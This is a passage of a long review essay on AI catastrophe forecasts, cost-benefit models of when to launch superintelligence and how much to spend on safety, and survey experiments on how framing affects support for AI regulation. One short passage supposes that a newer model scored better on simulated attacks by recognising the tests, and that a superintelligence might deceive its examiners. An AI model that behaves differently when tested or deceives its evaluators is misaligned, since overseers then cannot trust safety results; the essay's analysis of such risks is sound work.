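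Sceptics can also be missing from a broader survey because they decline to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to answer the 2023 survey because he thought many questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. About 15% of the researchers contacted answered. AI Impacts replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from worried people volunteering in large numbers. It also means that many respondents' estimates were first impressions.

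Wording affects estimates even among similar people. Grace and colleagues gave random groups different versions of the question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median estimate was 5% for such an outcome caused by any future advance in AI, and 10% for one caused by human inability to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Respondents seem to have made the same mistake as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

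Forecast dates are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. People who named the year by which human-level machines would have a 50% chance of existing gave answers about 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Respondents gave a date of 2047 for machines that could do all tasks but 2116 for machines that could do all occupations, although the two achievements are nearly the same.

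Definitions of catastrophe vary too. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions within five years. The underlying study, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks and counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a costly enough cyberattack would qualify even if it killed nobody. That threshold is far lower than the death of 10% of humanity, to which LEAP's experts gave at most a 1% chance by 2030.

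People also interpret the same words differently. One summit attendee put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they doubted would necessarily make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still strongly influenced it.

Some forecasts are about other people's opinions. LEAP asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, which could be later than its arrival. The median expert gave an 80% chance that they would agree before 2100, and expected this in 2050 if it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after a reader found that it had misdescribed another question of this kind, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

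The 10% in the table is also conditional on rapid progress, and quoting it without that condition would exaggerate the panel's view. The economists put the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress at 39%, 47% and 14%. If they are right, and the risk under moderate progress is between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress, the overall risk is between about 3% and 7%. This is only a rough guide because it combines median answers from two different groups.

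People who aren't sure of a small probability tend to choose a round number. AI Impacts discusses an experiment in which respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts doubts that its own 5% median comes from respondents rounding up such tiny numbers, because they would have written 0% or 1%, and many respondents gave 10% or more. That is a reasonable defence of the median. But if a change of format can have anything like this effect, the difference between 0.1% and 1% is too unreliable to base a cost-benefit calculation on.

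### What a good forecasting record is worth

Superforecasters earned their name by predicting political and economic events, mostly within a year or so. They could study similar past events and soon learned whether they had been right. That experience helps them judge whether a government will restrict an AI model, but it helps much less with predicting what happens after machines surpass people, which has no precedent.

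By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions had answers, allowing a partial check of the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. But both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred. Superforecasters, the group least worried about extinction, underestimated it most, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

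Forecasters still seem to underestimate AI progress. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the longest programming task any model could complete 80% of the time would be one that takes a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Panellists have begun to raise their forecasts of how important AI will be in 2040. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. If progress is faster than forecasters assumed, the rapid scenario deserves more weight. Giving it a 50% chance, moderate progress 40% and slow progress 10% would raise the rough estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 3–7% to 6–9%, and would also raise the expected gains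 in health and income.

Forecasters who were wrong about the speed of AI progress may still be right about its consequences. A superforecaster who misjudged AI's progress on a mathematics test might still understand better than an AI researcher how governments react to danger. LEAP's panellists disagreed about how governments would react. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity, and their record on AI benchmarks is little evidence of whether they are right.

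Waiting to see what happens will do little to settle the largest disagreement. The sceptics in the institute's exercise gave humanity a 99.88% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe until 2100, and the concerned experts gave it 80%. If humanity does avoid one, the sceptics will have given that outcome only about 1.25 times the probability that the concerned experts did (0.9988 ÷ 0.80). Someone who began by thinking the two sides equally likely to be right should then give the sceptics a 56% chance of being right. A catastrophe would be very strong evidence for the concerned experts' view, but it might leave no survivors to learn from it.

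Participants in the exercise therefore looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This turns a disagreement about 2100 into several predictions people can check within a few years. It works only if each side says beforehand how much a given answer would change its estimate, since otherwise both can explain away whatever happens.

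## Cost-benefit models of risk, delay and safety spending

Governments can't wait for forecasters to agree on the probability of catastrophe. Cost-benefit models assume a probability and calculate which choice would leave people better off. Economists and philosophers have used them to study how much risk is worth taking, how long to wait before launching a superintelligence, and how much to spend on making it safer. Their estimates of the acceptable risk range from about 2% to 97%, mostly because of differences in a few assumptions about what people value.

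### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. The risk figure is illustrative. In this model, people should keep using the AI as long as another year's growth is worth more to them than the added risk of death.

To compare the two, he needs to put a dollar value on life. American agencies will pay about $10 million to prevent one expected death. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life, about six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad for people as losing 6% of their consumption. Growth of 10% is worth more than that, so they should switch the AI on. As they get richer, staying alive matters more to them relative to extra money. They should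 stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because a 1% risk then cancels out the gain from 10% growth.

How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. A year of life then becomes worth ten times yearly consumption only after 40 years of using the AI, when people are 55 times richer. By then they have run a 33% risk of extinction.

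Economists often assume that extra money loses its value faster than logarithmic utility implies. They measure how fast with a number, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If γ is 3, they should stop after about two and a half years, when they have run a 2% risk.

The answer is just as sensitive to the annual risk. If the AI carries a 2% risk of extinction each year instead of 1%, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain, so people should never switch it on. With logarithmic utility, people should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the annual risk is 1% but none if it is 2%, and nobody can estimate the annual risk precisely enough to tell which case applies.

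In a second version of the model, the risk of extinction comes all at once, when people adopt the AI, and the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk that would be worth accepting.

| How fast money loses its value | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
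| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2, even infinite consumption adds little to wellbeing in Jones's model. The formula for wellbeing is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's and death scores zero. Life today scores 6, and life with infinite consumption scores 7. Someone who would otherwise stay at 6 forever should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death to reach 7. But ordinary growth would bring much of that improvement anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to one in 14, or about 7%.

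Better health has a much larger effect on how much risk people should accept. The model assumes that 1% of people die each year and that people discount the future by another 1% a year, so the future loses 2% of its value annually. If AI halves the death rate, the loss falls to 1.5%, and people should accept a risk of up to 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%, even with no rise in living standards. Higher incomes add only a few percentage points when γ is 2 or 3, because in the model extra dollars lose value as people get richer, unlike extra years of life.

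The case for taking a large risk therefore depends much more on what AI does for medicine than on what it does for GDP. Poor people also have more reason to take that risk than rich people do, because they gain more from extra consumption.

Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. If AI only makes people richer, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk in Jones's model, because extinction would destroy more. If AI also halves the death rate, a lower discount rate can raise the acceptable risk, because the longer lives of all later generations count for more. With infinite consumption and very little discounting, the acceptable risk then rises above 90%, even if γ is 3. In a simpler example with no discounting and a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

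### When the prize is a longer life

Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing starts from the medical benefit. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and asks when building it would raise life expectancy.

If a person has the same chance, m, of dying each year, their life expectancy is 1/m. Someone with a yearly risk of 2.5%, for example, can expect to live another 40 years. Let m₀ be the death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life in each case. If nobody ever launches, people can expect q₀/m₀ years, adjusted for quality. If somebody launches now, they can expect q₁/m₁ years if it goes well and none if it kills everyone. With a catastrophe probability of P, launching now is better than never launching if

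(1 − P) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀

which is the same as

P < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and therefore a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the quality of life doesn't change, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the probability of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Making life twice as good raises the 33% limit to 67%, but the 97% limit only to 98.6%.

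The LEAP panel forecasts that rapid AI progress would add only ten years to American lives. If everyone now alive gained that much, the limit would be 1 − 40/50, or 20%.

The 97% limit also assumes that people value a year of life in the year 3000 as much as a year of life next year. If they discount the future by 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years lived now, and 40 years are worth about 18. The limit then falls to 44%.

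### How long to wait

The choice between launching now and never launching omits the most obvious alternative, waiting until the technology is safer. Safety research reduces the risk during the wait, but some people die before the launch.

Suppose the catastrophe probability falls at a rate of k a year. If the launch is a year later, a share m₀ of people die first, and each loses the (1 − P)/m₁ years that they could have expected from it. Everyone else gains about k × P/m₁ years from the lower risk, plus the extra year they live before the gamble. The best time to launch is when the loss equals the gain:

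m₀ × (1 − P)/m₁ = k × P/m₁ + 1

Solving for P gives the risk at which to stop waiting:

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

With Bostrom's death rates, m₀ is 0.025 and m₁ is about 0.0007. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, k is about 0.105, and people should launch when the risk has fallen to 0.0243/0.130, or about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes a little over nine years to fall that far, close to the 9.4 years given by Bostrom's own formula and table.

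The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

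These figures match Bostrom's published table. (For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, he prints 14.3 years again, but his formula gives about 31, so this is probably a misprint.)

In the model, the acceptable risk of launching is highest when safety research is going badly. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, launching is the better choice even with a 69% chance that everyone will die, because waiting would lose more expected years of life than it saved. Most people would respond to such slow progress by not launching and looking for another way to cure diseases. The model leaves out that option because superintelligence is its only route to much longer lives.

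Bostrom also considers what would happen if death rates fell for other reasons. If people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%, they could wait 50 years with less risk of dying in that time than they now face in ten. But he treats this as a variation and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Someone who thinks weaker AI could find most of the cures has a strong reason to wait longer than the table suggests.

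Discounting also lengthens the wait. It adds the discount rate to the bottom of the fraction, so a rate of 3% lowers the launch point in the nine-year example from 19% to 15% and extends the wait to about 11 years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the same discount rate changes the advice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. But if life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as it is now, impatient people want to reach it sooner, and the wait is less than seven years when the risk falls by 10% a year.

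These answers are for an average person, but the best launch date depends on how many years someone has left. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. By the same formula, someone with eight years left should accept a risk of up to 54%, so they should want to launch today. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%. Bostrom argues that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, it should launch sooner, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose. A 20-year-old might reply that young people shouldn't have to follow that timetable, because they have more years at stake.

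### The case for a short pause at the end

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Before a superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have one, they can examine it in confinement and use its abilities to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

In one of his examples, the system is ready now and launching it immediately would carry a 50% risk. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months, to about 35%, then at 25% a year for the next year, to 26%, and at 5% a year or less after that. Under the model, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 26%, after 1.3 years, because waiting longer would lose more through deaths and discounting than it would gain in safety.

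If people can choose how fast to develop the system, hurrying is often the best choice in the model. Suppose superintelligence is five years away and safety research would cut the risk by 5% a year until then. With a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan would be what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": build the system at once, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

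This advice depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has observed in a superintelligence. Simulated attacks fell sharply from Mythos 5 to its successor, which may be a small example of such progress in weaker systems. But the fall may only mean that the newer model recognised the tests, and a superintelligence might be better at recognising them. If a superintelligence can deceive the people examining it, having it in the laboratory could be more dangerous than helpful.

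Plan A's ten-year delay is close to the nine years in the steady-progress example and far longer than the pause of about a year in this one. Both examples come from the same paper and start from the same 50% risk. Choosing between them requires knowing when safety research works best, which is an assumption in the model.

A pause also requires someone able to carry it out. A company that leads its rivals by a few months can use that time for safety work, and Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends when a competitor catches up. A government could impose a longer pause, but he lists many ways it might go wrong. It could come too early and exhaust the public's patience, or exempt military projects and push the work into secret programmes. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends.

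A pause might also never end. If the people in charge are always healthy and have decades to live, each new group may find it prudent to leave the launch to the next.

Bostrom therefore prefers a rule to a fixed launch date. Developers would launch soon if safety tests went well and keep working if they went badly. The rule helps only if the tests are informative and the people in charge would delay the launch after a bad result.

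Small technical choices can also affect the policy advice drawn from these models. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to allow a pause for safety work. A year later, he reported that an error had made his program stop at a nearby solution instead of searching for the best one. In the corrected results, pausing was worthwhile in some cases that the original had missed. A government that had relied on the original results could have rejected a useful pause.

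### What a count of life-years leaves out

Bostrom notes that P can also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people would then meet his condition if the other 3% lived for 1,400 years. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, compared with 40 if nobody launched. Almost everyone would call such a launch mass murder. The more cautious results have the same problem, because a 19% risk of extinction counts the same as the certain death of about 1.5 billion people.

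Bostrom replies that the simple model shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable. He adds that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance. The point about inequality is weak because it favours a gamble in which everyone may die over a disaster that leaves survivors who could rebuild. His first reply is better, but it means the calculation can't justify a launch without a further argument about which risks people may impose on others.

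The survivors matter because most people care whether humanity continues. Jones notes the same problem with his own model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He accepts that many people disagree and that their view could justify more caution.

On an impersonal view the omission is enormous, and Bostrom's own argument in *Astronomical Waste* would support much longer delays. Even a modest concern for later generations lengthens the best delay. In the nine-year example, launching at the best moment gives people now alive an average of about 910 more years. If they would give up a tenth of that for their descendants, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

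People who think that only existing people's interests count could reach a similar result, because existing people have wishes about the future. For example, many parents want their grandchildren to have children. Bostrom suggests that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since young people also want their parents to be saved, but his argument covers only people who are alive today. No similar wish offsets the wish for humanity to continue, which is always a reason for caution unless delay itself endangers humanity.

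Counting future generations doesn't automatically justify delaying AI, however. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* contrasts AI with a giant asteroid. The asteroid would prevent any later civilisation, whereas AIs that killed humanity might build one of their own. Someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing, whoever enjoys it, therefore needs a reason to think that the AIs' civilisation would be worse than ours. There are plausible reasons, such as the possibility that the AIs would feel nothing, but they have to be argued for separately.

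In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole exercise. He criticises Bostrom for measuring people's wellbeing while largely ignoring their preferences. He suspects that most ordinary people would think it absurd to be offered a 1,000-year life in return for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse. He also accuses Bostrom of promoting speed while keeping the option of saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does write that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, but readers are likely to remember the comparison with surgery better than that qualification.

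That comparison is least convincing on consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation, whereas a few companies or governments would decide whether to launch a superintelligence. Häggström thinks they should first get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't discuss this.

People who die during a delay haven't consented to it either, and this objection has some force, especially for patients who would gladly take the risk. But medical ethics treats delaying a treatment differently from imposing a risk. A company may not test a dangerous drug on people without their permission, even if it sincerely expects the drug to save more lives than the trial will take.

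### How much to spend on safety

Governments can pay for work that makes the launch of advanced AI safer, whatever the right launch date. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of a statistical life that American agencies use. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $10 million × 0.01 = $100,000 to each person. That is more than America's yearly output per person, about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next 20 years, spreading the $100,000 over that time gives $5,000 per person a year, or about 6% of GDP.

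The Covid pandemic is a rough comparison. The virus posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up almost 4% of GDP by limiting their economic activity. This shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a risk smaller than 1%, though Jones doesn't claim that the amount they gave up was the right one.

The $100,000 is the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk with certainty, but no programme is certain to do that. To allow for this, Jones assumes that money can eliminate only half of the 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. Optimal spending in his model is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. When he changes one assumption at a time, the optimal share ranges from 5.9%, if money can eliminate only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if he also counts one future generation as large as the present one.

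He also ran ten million simulations, varying the main assumptions at random. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. But in a third of them it was zero, typically because the risk was very low or because spending did little to reduce it.

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the $100,000. Spending at that rate for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and, in the model, cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The mismatch seems to arise because the model values life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as only one year's. With the full cost included, even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety under the main assumptions, so the best amount to spend is zero.

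This weakens the model's percentages more than it weakens the argument for spending. Nobody knows whether spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, but the first few billion dollars would probably do far more good per dollar than the last trillion, because governments can start with the cheapest and most useful measures.

It may be more helpful to ask how much a safety programme would have to reduce risk to justify its cost. Spending 1% of US GDP for ten years would cost each American about $8,500. Valuing a life at $10 million, this is worthwhile if it lowers each person's chance of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of the risk if the risk is 1%, or a sixtieth if it is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Officials can't measure such a reduction directly, but they can ask whether a proposal could plausibly achieve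 it.

AI companies have too little reason to pay for safety research, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Jones therefore raises the possibility of funding it with a tax on AI chips. The tax would also slow AI development a little, which a government that accepted Bostrom's case for speed would see as a drawback.

### Why governments need not adopt longtermism

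In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in the book *Essays on Longtermism*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that the cost-benefit analysis governments already apply to road safety and pollution justifies spending much more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, even if the lives of future generations count for nothing. They conclude that the case for spending heavily on existential risk doesn't depend on longtermism, as people often assume it does. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important moral priorities of our time. Jones cites their chapter and reaches the same conclusion about AI.

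Suppose a programme lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. It would save 340,000 lives in expectation. If each life is valued at $10 million, that benefit is worth $3.4 trillion, which would justify spending about 1.2% of GDP a year for ten years.

Shulman and Thornley think longtermist arguments are too demanding to be the basis of a democratic government's policy. If trillions of possible future lives count fully, people today should accept extreme hardship for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, and voters would not agree to that. Shulman and Thornley therefore advise longtermists to campaign for cost-benefit analysis instead. They expect this to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy would, which is plausible if the cheapest measures remove most of the risk that money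 can remove.

A value of life inferred from small risks becomes unrealistic when the risk is large. It implies that avoiding a 10% risk of death would be worth $1 million to each person, which is more than most people have.

Governments also tend to count only the benefits to their own citizens. A country of six million people would value the same reduction of a tenth of a percentage point at $60 billion, although everyone in the world would benefit. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the cost to others. An agreement to share costs would help, and it wouldn't require anyone to accept longtermism.

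Concern for future generations still affects how much is worth spending on measures that save few people now alive. For example, a refuge could allow 1,000 people to survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. If there is a 1% chance that it will be needed, it saves ten lives in expectation, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending $100 million on it. Any further spending would be for the sake of people who don't exist yet, and voters might be willing to pay for some of it.

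## Experiments on how describing the stakes changes support for regulation

Voters are more likely to pay for safety if they think the danger is real and that their government can do something about it. Campaigners and companies try to influence both beliefs by choosing which stakes to stress, a practice called framing. Researchers measure its effect with survey experiments. They randomly assign each participant to read one of two messages or nothing, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in other ways, so a large enough difference in their answers is probably due to the messages.

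Experiments so far suggest that describing AI's dangers raises support for regulation a little, from a level that is already high. An ordinary poll can't measure this effect, because if 70% of people support a law, we can't tell how many of them would have supported it before they heard about extinction.

### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Some researchers who study AI's present harms, such as biased decisions and fake images, worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group saw five headlines with short summaries about extinction, another saw five about present harms, a third saw five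 about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points. That increase is proportionally smaller, and it could have been due to chance once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

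Reading about extinction did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the clearest sign that extinction risk distracts from present harms, but after correction it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, well within the range of chance.

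These experiments can't settle whether concern about extinction distracts governments from other dangers. Even if voters can worry about two dangers at once, a regulator with 50 staff has to choose which to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and for a petition, but their article gives no results for either. Their experiments are good evidence that headlines can change what people believe about AI, but not that this makes people want more regulation.

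### From alarm to support for regulation

An experiment with about 3,000 Americans in May 2024 tested whether news articles about AI's effects changed support for regulation. Some participants read a mock article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Others read one of similar length on how AI would damage them, and a control group read only a definition of AI. The critical article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, but it raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The favourable article raised expectations by 0.40 points and did not reduce support for regulation.

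The groups may have differed in more than what they read, because the survey removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but could not remove equally hasty people from the control group, which had no article to read.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar pattern with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI's energy use rivals that of whole countries, and others read that AI can save energy. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative message lowered belief that AI would help the environment by 29 points and raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 5 points. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made hardly any difference.

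In both experiments, support for regulation changed only about a fifth to a quarter as much as beliefs did. One likely reason is that many people already wanted regulation, so there were few left for an alarming message to persuade. Another is that people can accept that a danger is serious and still doubt that their government would handle it well.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested descriptions of the economic stakes on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either nothing or a statement by a fictitious politician who was pessimistic, optimistic or balanced about automation and AI. Of those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which warned of worse working conditions and fewer jobs, raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage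 points. The balanced statement raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

Hearing about AI's benefits seems to do little to turn people against regulation, but it can raise their support for subsidies and tax credits. The positive environmental message cut support for stricter rules by 4 points, which may have been chance, but raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. The comparison is biased towards the subsidy, because the message described the energy savings in buildings that the subsidy would pay for. Battiston and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect when their optimistic statement raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 points.

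### Fear, hope and whether regulation would work

Those messages varied how good or bad AI sounded, while an Oxford master's dissertation kept the danger the same and varied the tone. The student, who posted the results online as Johanna, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the danger, one stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

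The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The fearful article also produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. But support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines was highest among readers of the hopeful article. All three articles raised support for the agency compared with the control group. The differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that hope raises support for the agency more than fear does.

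The results suggest why a frightening article might not win more support for regulation than a hopeful one. People were more likely to support regulation if they felt more afraid or if they thought it would be effective. The frightening article produced more fear, but readers found the hopeful one more credible, and it did more to convince them that regulation could work. A reader who learns that AI may kill everyone, but not how anyone could prevent it, has little reason to want a new agency.

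Support for a pause may depend less on that belief, because someone who doubts that officials could manage a dangerous technology can still want companies to stop building it. This would fit the finding that fear was associated with more support for a pause and hope with less.

The explanation is less certain than the articles' effects because Johanna randomly assigned the articles, not people's confidence in regulation. People who already trusted the government may have both expected more from a new agency and been more willing to support one. Each tone had only one article, so another difference between the articles could explain the results. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

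*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports a survey about the European Union's AI rules. People who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more aware of the rules, but this did not translate directly into support for regulation. Support depended more on whether people thought existing policy went far enough. These findings are correlations, but they offer some indirect evidence against the idea that campaigners only need to make more people aware of AI.

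### Concern and action

Politicians can ignore public opinion if nobody acts on it. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund, the British research group Social Change Lab describes a "mobilization gap": polls find that most people worry about AI and want stronger rules, but very few join a campaign or pressure politicians.

Battiston and colleagues found such a gap within a single experiment. They offered participants a choice of three petitions on Change.org, and 45% of those who had read no statement said they would sign a petition. The pessimistic statement, which had raised demand for intervention the most, had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness by 3 to 3.5 percentage points, mainly among people who had no clear view of AI's effects beforehand. Only about 3% of all participants actually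 signed a petition.

Some campaigners conclude that they should talk about something other than extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Participants answered 15 questions, in each picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential change builds, and pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives.

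Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper openly argues for mobilising the public to demand stronger AI policy. That didn't necessarily distort the ranking, but the method also has limits. Asking people to pick the best of four messages shows which one they prefer, but not whether any of them changed their minds. Existential risk could rank last and still raise support for regulation, as it did in the Oxford study. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular one, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected political action with the risk to their own job.

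People can also be wrong about what will motivate them. When researchers asked, people said that gentle and polite climate messages would motivate them. But in a trial on 350,000 people, urgent messages worked better, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*.

In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran an experiment that came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology entrepreneur's post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the results. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

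That is far more than the 3% in the three-country experiment, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why. Convenience may contribute to the difference, since Battiston and colleagues could offer the Change.org link only at the end of their survey.

Messages about extinction ranked last in both message tests. Messages about jobs ranked first in the American test, but in the British test they ranked well behind messages about the environment, which came first. The American test had no messages about the environment, which might have ranked first there too. Neither ranking contradicts the experiments in which warnings about extinction changed people's beliefs, because such a warning can make people take the danger more seriously and still be a poor way to get them to sign something.

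### What people want before anyone persuades them

A message about the stakes acts on preferences people already have, and these are fairly consistent across countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

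People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps for the other two features were about a quarter as large. The preference for safety was clear in six of the seven countries, but in China it was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

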